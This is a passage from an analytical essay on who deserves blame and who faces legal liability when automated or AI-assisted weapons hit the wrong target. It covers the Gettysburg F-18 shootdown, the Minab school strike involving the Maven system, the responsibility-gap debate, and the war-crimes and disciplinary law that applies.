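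Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Because both missiles left within about a minute, even a prompt order might not have saved either jet.

The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain, Justin Hodges, "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They criticised people throughout the chain of command, including for relying too much on the ship's technology, but blamed Hodges most, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. It quotes them as calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", though TWZ's version has "responsible" instead of "reasonable". The investigators also acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him.

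Whether Hodges was a moral crumple zone depends mostly on another of their findings, that he could have understood the faults in IFF and Link 16 and allowed for them. Several members of the crew told investigators that IFF trouble was frequent. A captain who knows this can order his crew, hours before any missile is in the air, to confirm unknown tracks in some other way before firing. If this finding is right, Hodges had much more control than the Patriot tactical director had in the seconds after launch. But the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the redactions in the report make it hard to tell how much Hodges knew that night.

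It is also unclear whether Hodges lost his job over the shootdown. He left the ship in January 2025, and TWZ and Air Force Times write that he was "relieved", but the Navy uses that word for both dismissals and routine changes of command. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command wrote that the Truman's captain lost his command after a later collision because of "a loss of confidence in his ability to command", but it wrote nothing similar about Hodges. That may mean his departure was routine, but the Navy redacted the names and punishments from all the investigations, so nobody outside the Navy can be sure. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

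The same statement attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or Aegis. Yet Navy officials told reporters on the same day that the IFF fault was a software problem affecting many ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Anyone who read only the statement would have thought that the equipment had worked. The Aviationist reported both that no mechanical failure had contributed and that the IFF had malfunctioned.

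Some of the blame went beyond the ship. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote when he approved the investigation that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the strike group. Admissions like this are rare in these cases, and this one counts against the view that senior officers always let the operator take the blame. However, he seems to have faced few consequences, and the admission did not make the headlines.

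### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other estimates are higher. AP (2026) calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The site had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. An American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input,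 and its automated replacement is years late.

During the war, the US military used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets to commanders. Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in it, and the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the bombing, though he gave no evidence. A few days later, unnamed American officials gave a preliminary finding, reported by Futurism citing the New York Times, that officers at Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Investigators were still looking into whether AI had contributed, but the officials said the bombing was "human error" either way. The Washington Post's (2026) sources also said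 an intelligence error was the probable cause.

The officials had therefore blamed people before anyone had finished examining the machine. Elish would expect this in the first days after a highly publicised accident. But "human error" could have referred to the reviewers who left the entry unchanged, the officials who ran two databases that did not exchange data, the officers who prepared the coordinates or the commander who approved the strike, so it did not single out an operator. The analyst, the only person known to have spotted the problem, had recorded it seven years earlier.

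A later Bloomberg investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven had recommended it for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

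These sources were anonymous, and people inside an organisation under investigation may have their own reasons to blame software, or cuts that somebody else ordered. Publishing the Pentagon's findings would help settle the matter. The investigating officer submitted a first version in April, lawmakers told reporters, but Central Command held on to it (Egypt Independent, 2026). By July, military leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release the findings, and late that month the Pentagon had still not announced a date.

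The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. He was probably right, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. But a person who approves a list of targets can make the final decision on each one without learning what the software left out.

Officials were quick to clear Maven of blame, but Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports from Bloomberg's coverage. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also reviews planned targets more thoroughly before it authorises a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, so a person would need to fix the entry that put the school on the list.

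### Approving targets at speed

The Minab strike involved no handback, and no incoming missile forced a quick decision. Any shortage of time came from the pace commanders had chosen. The building had been in a database for years and would still be there the next day, so they could have delayed the strike until someone had looked at a recent photograph.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Reviewers working in parallel could have spent longer than that on each target. Ten teams working around the clock could have spent about 42 minutes on each, and a hundred teams about seven hours. The time available to a reviewer in a planned campaign therefore depends on staffing as much as on software, so the reported cuts matter.

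Extra time would not help a reviewer who has no new information. If Maven takes a building's label from the target database and the reviewer reads the same entry, the labels will match because they come from the same source. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the reviewer's share of responsibility would be close to zero whether the review took a minute or an hour. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado also had no separate source to check its missing IFF reply against. In Minab, a recent satellite image or the analyst's 2019 note would have helped more than extra time.

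An example with invented numbers shows why speed still matters. Suppose one database entry in 200 is out of date and a military prepares 50 strikes a day by hand. It will list one wrong target about every four days. If software lets it prepare 1,000 strikes a day from the same database, it will list five wrong targets a day. The software is no less accurate than the people it replaced, but reviewers have twenty times as many mistakes to catch. If they check every building against recent images and spot nine out of ten errors, one wrong target gets through every two days. If they only reread the entries, all five get through every day.

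The moral crumple zone extends to planned strikes, but to different people. An analyst who must clear hundreds of entries in a shift without current imagery has as little real control as a Patriot operator with ten seconds. A commander has far more control. Under American doctrine, commanders can order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether anyone requested it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's original Maven project, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so some of the responsibility belongs to people who left their posts long before the war.

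The finding that staff trusted Maven too much attributes part of what happened to the software, but it also describes a failing of the people who used it. The Navy's investigators wrote much the same about the Gettysburg's crew. Judging whether the staff's trust was unreasonable would require knowing how often Maven's recommendations had been right, what the staff had learned about its mistakes, and whether anyone had given them the time and means to check the recommendations, none of which is public.

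AI may also have made less difference than the attention to it suggests, since armed forces bombed the wrong buildings on bad information before they had Maven, and often punished nobody severely for it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The first, in 2015, killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and the second, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The Pentagon disciplined 16 people over the first strike, none of whom faced criminal charges, and nobody over the second.

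### Comparing the four cases

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Flight 752, 2020 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine showed | A climbing aircraft, under a changed track number | A target in the wrong direction | Friendly jets as "unknown" | A school as a military site |
| Time | Four minutes | Less than a minute | Two missiles fired in about a minute | Years to correct the entry, minutes to draw up a list |
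| What people could have known | The aircraft was climbing | They had moved the launcher and had no permission to fire | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable | An analyst had reported changes at the site |
| Named as the cause | The crew, under stress | The launcher's crew | Mainly the captain | "Human error" and old data |
| Punished | Nobody | Ten people, the launcher's commander most heavily | Kept secret | Nobody publicly |
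| Wrong with the system | Reused track numbers, confusing displays | Misalignment, failed link to command | IFF software, data link | Unconnected databases, too few checks on Maven's advice |
| Moral crumple zone? | In the explanation, but not in the punishment | Doubtful, since the operator broke a rule | Partly | Not so far |

None of the four is as clear an example as Flight 447. The Vincennes fits Elish's account of how people explain accidents, because investigators cleared a badly designed system and faulted the crew that had to use it, but the Navy then protected the crew. The Gettysburg comes closest. Its captain took most of the official blame for a shootdown in which faulty equipment played a large part, though the investigators thought he could have allowed for the faults. In Iran, low-ranking men went to prison while their superiors apparently did not, but this looks more like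 ordinary scapegoating, because automation played a minor role. In Minab, no individual has taken the blame, so the concept does not apply unless the Pentagon's report names one.

In all three American cases, and to some extent in the Patriot shootdowns, officials attributed the mistake mainly to people, and engineers then spent years or millions of dollars changing the machine. Those changes don't amount to an admission of fault, since any sensible organisation improves its equipment after an accident. But if better displays or working IFF would probably have prevented the attack, then the equipment's flaws were among its causes, and official explanations should give them as much space as the crew's errors.

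More deaths did not mean more punishment. The Navy disciplined nobody after 290 people died on Flight 655, yet it took some kind of action against the Gettysburg's operators, whose missiles killed nobody. The victims' nationality, the politics of the time and the Navy's habits in different decades could all explain this, but four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The way these cases were chosen further limits any conclusion. All of them ended in a mistaken attack, and they are well known partly because people were already arguing about the machine. They therefore cannot show how often operators are unfairly blamed or how often operators prevent a disaster. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times in little over a year, and Navy officials told TWZ that more than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the fighting.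 Most of those engagements never led to a public investigation. Crews who correctly held their fire, like the one on the Sides, usually enter the record only because someone else fired.

The choice of cases also over-represents armed forces that investigate themselves. The Pentagon examined the Vincennes and the school strike, the US Navy the Gettysburg, and Iranian authorities Flight 752. Outside investigators can place the blame elsewhere. In 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Bode and Watts note that the launcher was probably operating without the rest of its battery and without access to civilian air traffic data, so its crew may well not have known what they were shooting at. Dutch prosecutors put four men on trial for helping to obtain and deploy the weapon.

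## When does an operator deserve the blame?

The crew that fired the Buk caused 298 deaths, but that alone does not show that they deserved the blame. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish between causing a harm, having to answer for it and being to blame for it. A person causes a harm if their conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. They have to answer for it, meaning others can fairly ask for their reasons, if they could also have chosen not to cause it and could reasonably have foreseen it. To deserve blame, they must meet all these conditions and have fallen short of a duty or of the care people owe one another.

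The operator discussed earlier has 15 seconds to stop a weapon that has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. If the weapon fires, the operator is one of the causes, because a veto would have prevented the shot. That would be true even if no human could react that fast. It is less clear that the operator had control. On the worked example's assumptions, about 75 of 100 such operators would fail to stop the shot, 69 because they decided too late and 6 because they decided wrongly. With 45 seconds, only about 27 would fail, and about 18 of those would have decided in time but wrongly, so an investigator could ask about their reasons.

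The six who decide wrongly may have an excuse too. If they see only the machine's label and the missing IFF reply that contributed to it, as the soldiers who shot down the Tornado did, they have little reason to suspect a mistake. In a chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, Devitt argues that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and decided freely. Her one exception is people who kept themselves ignorant. The same reasoning applies to people who caused their own inability to intervene. An operator who fell asleep on watch can do nothing useful in the last 15 seconds, but could have stayed awake. An inquiry into such a short engagement should therefore focus mainly on the hours and months before it, when the operator and many others had real choices.

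### The responsibility gap

If the operator does not deserve the blame, perhaps nobody does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias began with the traditional rule that the operator answers for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The rule is fair because the operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and so gives them control over it. An operator with less control has less responsibility, so nobody would blame a NASA technician for losing a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive.

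Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement. The manufacturer can't predict what they will do, so it can't tell the operator in a manual. Matthias thought that nobody would have enough control over these machines to be responsible for a growing class of harms, and he called this the responsibility gap.

The traditional rule holds operators responsible when their machine works to specification. This also helps to explain why it was so damaging to the crew of the Vincennes that Aegis had "performed as designed". But the rule is fair only if the operators know what the specification implies. The Army never taught its Patriot crews that the system misidentified aircraft, so the system could follow its rules exactly and still surprise them.

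Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, much as in the story Kneer and Christen later used, and asked who would be responsible. The programmers are not at fault if they warned the buyer that the weapon might choose wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices they could not predict. The commanding officer could accept the risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire knowing that some shells will land in the wrong place. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls the result. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

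Sparrow considered human approval of each attack but did not expect it to last. In air combat especially, he thought, a person would often have too little time to decide. He also doubted that a pilot who relies on a computer to mark aircraft as friend or foe is fully responsible for shooting at the wrong one. Armed forces could make the commander take the blame, but he thought that would risk "a grave injustice to our own military personnel". A commander blamed in this way fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, though Sparrow was writing twelve years before Elish's full account of it.

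A responsibility gap exists when nobody deserves the blame for a harm. After a terrible accident, the public may still demand a culprit, and the operator is the easiest to find. The operator can then become a moral crumple zone, taking blame that nobody deserves. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines people working with robot swarms, connects the two ideas in this way. It also describes an "active" gap, which exists before any harm occurs, when no human is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent it. A late handback creates this kind of gap even if the console has a working veto button.

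A moral crumple zone can also form where there is no responsibility gap. At Three Mile Island, the designers had given the control room no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they deserved at least some of the blame. A lack of punishment does not prove that a gap exists either. No one seems to have been punished for the Patriot shootdowns, but the system followed fixed rules and the Army's own tests had exposed the problem, so it is much more likely that the people who deserved some blame never received it than that no one deserved any.

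### Critics who deny the gap

Several philosophers and military writers think that Matthias and Sparrow give up too early on holding someone responsible. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, argues that unpredictability is no excuse for people who chose to accept it. If politicians and commanders know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable and use it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the problem share that responsibility. Including operators is awkward, because a soldier may know that a weapon is unreliable but have no control over whether the unit uses it.

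Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a similar argument using a case that involves no machine. Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. He had earlier told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his commanders kept him on duty. Schieman thinks they deserve blame for letting a man who could not tell the right targets from the wrong ones carry a weapon, and that commanders who deploy a machine with the same defect would deserve it too. The machine's commanders can limit where, when and against what it may fire. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness" to Sparrow's complaint that this is unfair on commanders.

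In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by a US military institute, Filler makes the most emphatic recent case that AI leaves the structure of responsibility unchanged. He argues that weapons have never had intentions, while the people who authorise them always have. In his view, accountability gaps result from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions. He holds that commanders control a fast weapon mainly through testing, limits on its use and the decision to switch it on, rather than through a last-second veto. He also warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control and leave their subordinates to answer for the result.

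Green's commanders had plenty of warning, but *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a system acting at machine speed may generate no information that would alert a commander before the harm occurs. This is a good reply when a new weapon fails in a way nobody had seen in testing, but a poor one for Patriot, whose problems had shown up in tests for years.

Other defenders of autonomous weapons compare them with human soldiers, who also commit harms that nobody answers for. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) objects that this comparison overlooks the usual arrangement, since many states are combining people with AI instead of replacing them. It also warns against accepting the existing gap as inevitable or misplacing responsibility. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics &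 International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz thinks the gap remains open because most attempts to close it concentrate on legal compliance, and a lawful attack can still be unethical.

On either side of this dispute, the operator with 15 seconds does not deserve blame for a shot that they had no realistic chance to stop. If Miller, Schieman and Filler are right, most of the blame belongs to the people who bought, authorised and set up the weapon, while on Sparrow's view it may belong to nobody. People who deny the gap therefore often agree with Elish about moral crumple zones, even when they say that AI has changed nothing.

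### Operators who really are negligent

Some operators do behave badly, and calling them moral crumple zones could become an excuse. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver in the Uber test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, had "certainly been acting negligently". But they object that she alone carried criminal liability, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures and Uber's self-driving division faced no charges.

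Elish's claim can hold even when the operator is guilty, because it concerns blame that exceeds control. The driver could deserve a good deal of blame and still receive too much. But critics are right that showing failures by the company does nothing to clear her, because one party's guilt does not reduce another's. Schieman makes this point about Green and his commanders, whose negligence made him no less guilty.

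In experiments by Awad and colleagues, people blamed a machine less for the same mistake when a person had also failed to prevent it. A negligent operator may therefore protect the manufacturer more than a blameless one would, because the manufacturer can point to a real fault. The practical answer is to investigate each party's conduct separately, and to finish investigating the manufacturer even after the operator has confessed.

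### What soldiers and captains accept

Soldiers accept a dangerous role with duties attached, and one of those duties may be to act as the last check on a weapon. The objection is that someone who takes on that duty can hardly complain about being blamed for failing at it.

Whether operators deserve blame for failing in a duty they accepted depends on whether the duty was reasonable. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. Their example of an unrealistic demand is taking over a self-driving vehicle instantly. The Patriot crews' role had similar defects. They were trained to fire early and trust the system, which conflicted with acting as a check on it, and the meaning of a routine order had recently changed for the tactical director. A soldier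 can accept a duty to stay alert, know the equipment and report faults. But accepting an impossible duty does not oblige a soldier to fulfil it, and the army cannot fairly blame the soldier for failing.

Navies go further and hold captains answerable for almost everything that happens aboard. As Filler explains, a captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision can still lose her command. This looks odd under Porter and colleagues' scheme, because she neither chose nor foresaw the collision, but she was responsible for training the watch and decided whom to trust on the bridge. Filler says that navies remove leaders for failing to build crews that can act responsibly without constant supervision, not for every mishap. The practice also gives captains a strong reason to find weaknesses before they cause an accident.

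This justification depends on authority, so it does not extend to a junior operator. A captain can rearrange a watch, order more drills or keep a ship in port, but an operator can't make a display clearer or a handback earlier, and fear of punishment will not shorten the time a person needs to understand a radar track. Accountability did improve performance in the simulator experiment that Cummings described, but it helped people who had time to check the machine. When crews have 15 seconds to decide, they may learn only which mistake their superiors will forgive, as they did from the Navy's treatment of the Stark's captain.

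Even captains can get more blame than they should. A captain has to answer for his ship, which is a reason to question him first, but it does not show that he is the person most at fault. The captain of the Gettysburg could perhaps have allowed for the faulty IFF, but he could not rewrite its software. If his superiors treat the matter as settled because he is answerable for the ship, they have no reason to ask who sent it to sea with that software.

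### Accepting blame in advance

Consent might make it fair to hold someone responsible for things they could not control. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a president, general or other person of high standing should have to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does as a condition of holding office. They call this a "blank check". They admit that it resembles scapegoating, since the person may have no causal link to the harm apart from the agreement. They argue that consent distinguishes the two, because the official accepts the burden knowingly, in exchange for prestige, and would also get the credit if the weapon behaved well. Under their proposal, the weapon should not be deployed unless someone agrees to these terms.

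The proposal is clever, but it is more convincing as a way to find someone to punish than as a way to find someone who deserves blame for the particular attack. The official might instead deserve blame for signing without good reason to trust the weapon. Blaming the official for that is close to Miller's view, and it doesn't require a special contract.

Champagne and Tonkens's proposal does not support blaming operators, because it requires that a person's consent to responsibility be informed and uncoerced. They say that whoever forces a person to accept responsibility is arguably responsible instead, and they would let frontline soldiers formally record their refusal to share responsibility. A private whose sergeant assigns him to a console, and who has never heard of the system's false tracks, has given nothing like informed consent.

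In *A Moral Bind* (2023), Chomanski doubts that armed forces would enforce such promises. He examines a later version by Taddeo and Blanchard, who call accepting responsibility in advance a "moral gambit" and limit it to non-lethal weapons. He notes that in the American military a commander usually decides whether a case goes to trial, even when an investigation might cast doubt on the commander's own judgement. Since the Pentagon punished nobody for its mistaken 2021 strike in Afghanistan, it seems unlikely to punish a senior officer for something a machine did unexpectedly.

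If armed forces did enforce the promise, Chomanski warns, officials might refuse to use a weapon that would save lives, because people blame them for visible disasters and seldom for the harm caused by waiting. He compares them with American drug regulators. In the early 1980s, a team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, but a supervisor who agreed that it was safe and effective would not sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Chomanski concedes that soldiers may tolerate more risk than regulators. The proposal is also meant to make the person who decides to deploy a weapon somewhat more cautious, and that person, unlike the crew, usually has days or months to decide.

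### What would count against the idea?

Almost every accident involves some earlier decision by a designer or manager, so a writer could call nearly any blamed operator a moral crumple zone. Applied that broadly, the term would not explain any of the cases. To avoid this, anyone who uses the term has to say what evidence would make them withdraw it.

For a single accident, the best evidence would come from putting other trained crews in a simulator with the same display, orders and time to decide. If most of them stopped the shot, the original operator probably had enough control to deserve blame. If most of them fired, the operator did no worse than their colleagues, and investigators should look at the crews' shared training and equipment. The test would have to hide its purpose, since crews who expect a friendly aircraft are more likely to see one. Records showing that the operator ignored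 a clear contrary warning, or had caused the shortage of time, would also count against calling the case a moral crumple zone. So would evidence that designers and commanders took a share of the blame that matched their control.

Elish claims more broadly that blame tends to fall on people with little control. This would be wrong if, across a large and representative set of accidents, operators who could have done less were blamed less. The experiment with Robyn, the driver who had to take over immediately, is evidence for the claim, because participants' ratings of her ability to avoid the crash made no detectable difference to how responsible they held her. The Tornado case is evidence against it, because two investigations considered what the crew could have known and cleared them. A dozen famous accidents are too few and too unrepresentative to show which outcome is more typical.

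### Moral injury

Operators may also blame themselves. An operator who fails to stop a shot within 15 seconds may deserve no blame and still suffer moral injury, the lasting psychological harm that can come from feeling guilty about something one did or could not prevent.

Devitt treats this as a risk that armed forces create. Militaries tend to blame unlawful killing on "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. She adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the institution has put in an impossible position. Software layers steer them towards an algorithm's assessment, and society punishes them when that assessment is wrong. She draws on Neta Crawford, who argues that much of the civilian harm armies call accidental comes from their rules, procedures and training, and that blaming soldiers who snap hides this.

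According to Devitt, people in such teams may become detached from what they are doing, or may suffer moral injury. The detachment resembles Cummings's moral buffer. The same console could plausibly have either effect, depending on the person and on how the engagement ends, so a crew that feels little responsibility during a watch may still feel guilty after an accident. Devitt suggests that armed forces treat the problem partly as a workplace health and safety issue, and that researchers who interview operators about their decisions also ask how responsible they felt. Both can be done before anyone has died and without an inquiry into who was at fault.

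Filler is wary of removing the burden altogether. He regards moral injury as a harm, but also as a sign that killing still carries moral weight, and he fears that armed forces will kill more readily if nobody feels it. This is a serious argument about commanders, whose hesitation can prevent an attack, but a poor reason to leave operators with guilt over shots they could not have stopped, because their guilt comes too late to restrain anybody. An inquiry that established how many seconds they had, and how many a trained person needs, would serve them better, even if nobody was considering punishing them.

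## Whom can the law reach after a wrongful engagement?

An operator can deserve blame without having broken any law, or be punished despite deserving little blame. After a weapon attacks the wrong target, the law might hold the operator, the commander, the state or the manufacturer liable, and each case requires different proof. Most court decisions about automated weapons are American, and they protect suppliers more than an outsider might expect.

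### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of war for which a court can convict an individual. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, explains that the accused must have acted "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. According to a commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, a reckless person is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary negligence, such as acting without thinking about the consequences, is not enough. Under the stricter default rule in the statute of the International Criminal Court, the accused must have meant to cause the harm or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

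An operator who has 15 seconds to judge a radar track and mistakes an airliner for a missile meets none of these conditions. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, writes that an honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness alike. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Time pressure makes a claim of honest mistake more credible, but the defence does not depend on it. If the victims are friendly troops, a war crimes charge is even less likely, because the law of war crimes mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded.

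An operator who knew that the system often mislabelled airliners but approved every shot anyway might be reckless. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system, so their conduct was far from reckless. An unwarned crew is therefore safer from prosecution than one that knows about the faults, which is fair, because the crew that knows has more chance to prevent the harm.

American military law sets a higher bar. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) notes that the US military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, so recklessness would not suffice. The Uniform Code of Military Justice also lists no specific war crimes, so prosecutors must charge soldiers with ordinary offences such as murder or involuntary manslaughter. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer, likens applying these offences to a mistaken strike to forcing "a square peg through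 a round hole".

### Mistakes made slowly

People who plan a strike over days can less easily claim an honest mistake. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failures in Minab were so obvious that the planners could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

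Kumar reports a more cautious statement, signed in April 2026 by over 100 experts based in the United States. The signatories wrote that the strike probably violated the law of war, and that it could also be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, though Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

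The dispute is about what particular people knew. An officer who suspected the database entry was out of date and approved the strike without checking took a conscious risk, while one who never thought about it was negligent and, on Heller's account, not a criminal. The analyst's note from 2019 proves that somebody had noticed the change, but not that anyone who approved the strike knew of it. A prosecutor can't establish a guilty mind by combining one person's knowledge with another person's decision.

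Trumbull's *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) argues that this law cannot provide the clarity the public wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians, which is one reason to doubt early verdicts. The most recent legal analysis addresses the attack and accountability for it in separate articles. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examined the evidence that the strike violated the law of war, and *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* then took up American accountability. The separation matters because a strike can be unlawful even if no individual had the state of mind that a war crime requires.

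### The lower bar for discipline

Armed forces can discipline people for much less than a war crime. The Red Cross commentary that excludes negligence from war crimes says that failing to take precautions, particularly failing to seek precise information, deserves at least disciplinary sanctions. In American military law, negligence is enough to convict someone of dereliction of duty. The prosecution must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it.

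Failing at a duty through ineptitude is not dereliction. The American manual for courts-martial gives the example of a recruit who tries hard at rifle training and still fails to qualify. By the same reasoning, an operator who concentrated on a radar track but could not identify it in 15 seconds was not derelict. One who had wandered off, or had not bothered to learn the console's modes, might well be.

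A reprimand or removal from command requires even less, because a superior can impose either without a trial. The captain of the Truman, for example, lost command of the ship because an admiral had lost confidence in them. Discipline of this kind is quick, but nobody has to test the evidence in open court. The inquiry into Minab began as what the US Army calls a 15-6 investigation, in which an officer establishes facts and makes recommendations to the commander who ordered it. Kumar writes that American inquiries into strikes from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 concentrated on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes.

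Distinguishing neglect from inability would have helped the Army board that wanted to reprimand the Patriot tactical director. Not knowing what his order would do looks much more like neglect than failing to stop the missiles in time does.

### Why command responsibility fits a machine's error badly

A commander can commit a war crime directly, for example by ordering an unlawful attack or by recklessly sending into a city a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Separately, under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for failing to act on a subordinate's crimes. The prosecution must prove that a subordinate committed a crime, and that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. For the failure to act, something close to gross negligence can be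 enough, so the doctrine looks like a promising way to reach people who field a faulty weapon.

Crootof explains why command responsibility usually fails. A machine cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake has not committed one, so the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Effective control is also doubtful, since a commander can't punish a machine and may be unable to call off an attack that happens faster than a person can react. It is also unclear what would count as a warning. An international tribunal has required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry", but one weapon's mistake may not put a commander on notice about every weapon of the same model.

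Before the second Patriot shootdown, the loss of the Tornado had given commanders plenty of warning, and they controlled both the crews and the batteries' operating mode. They still would not have been liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, because nobody below them had committed a crime. The lack of an underlying crime is therefore a bigger obstacle to liability than the machine's speed or unpredictability.

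### Heller's reply

Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons. Heller accepts that such weapons will sometimes do things for which no one is criminally responsible, but he thinks this is an objection to them only if the gap is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. For example, if the wind blows bombs aimed at a military base into a neighbouring village, neither the bombardier nor his commander is criminally responsible.

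He also thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of finding a culprit among the many people who build and operate a weapon. Suppose a machine kills police officers because it cannot distinguish their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who switched it on may not have known about the flaw, but if a programmer did, a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Command responsibility does not require the prosecution to name the subordinate, as long as that person must have belonged to a group under the commander's control. Someone who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably will also find it hard to plead ignorance if it does so again.

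Heller is right that criminal law excuses human and mechanical mistakes on the same terms. He considers it critical how often each occurs, and expects machines eventually to make fewer such errors than soldiers, who get tired, frightened and angry. But unlike most soldiers' misjudgements, a software fault can be present in every battery that runs the program, so a low average error rate could still produce a cluster of accidents.

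His comparison also leaves out discipline for mistakes that are not crimes. The army can discipline a soldier for his own mistake if he carelessly shoots at an ambulance, but if a machine does so, it can discipline only the people around the machine, and the operator is the closest. The gap in criminal law may be the same size in both cases, but there is pressure to punish someone else for the error only when a machine made it.

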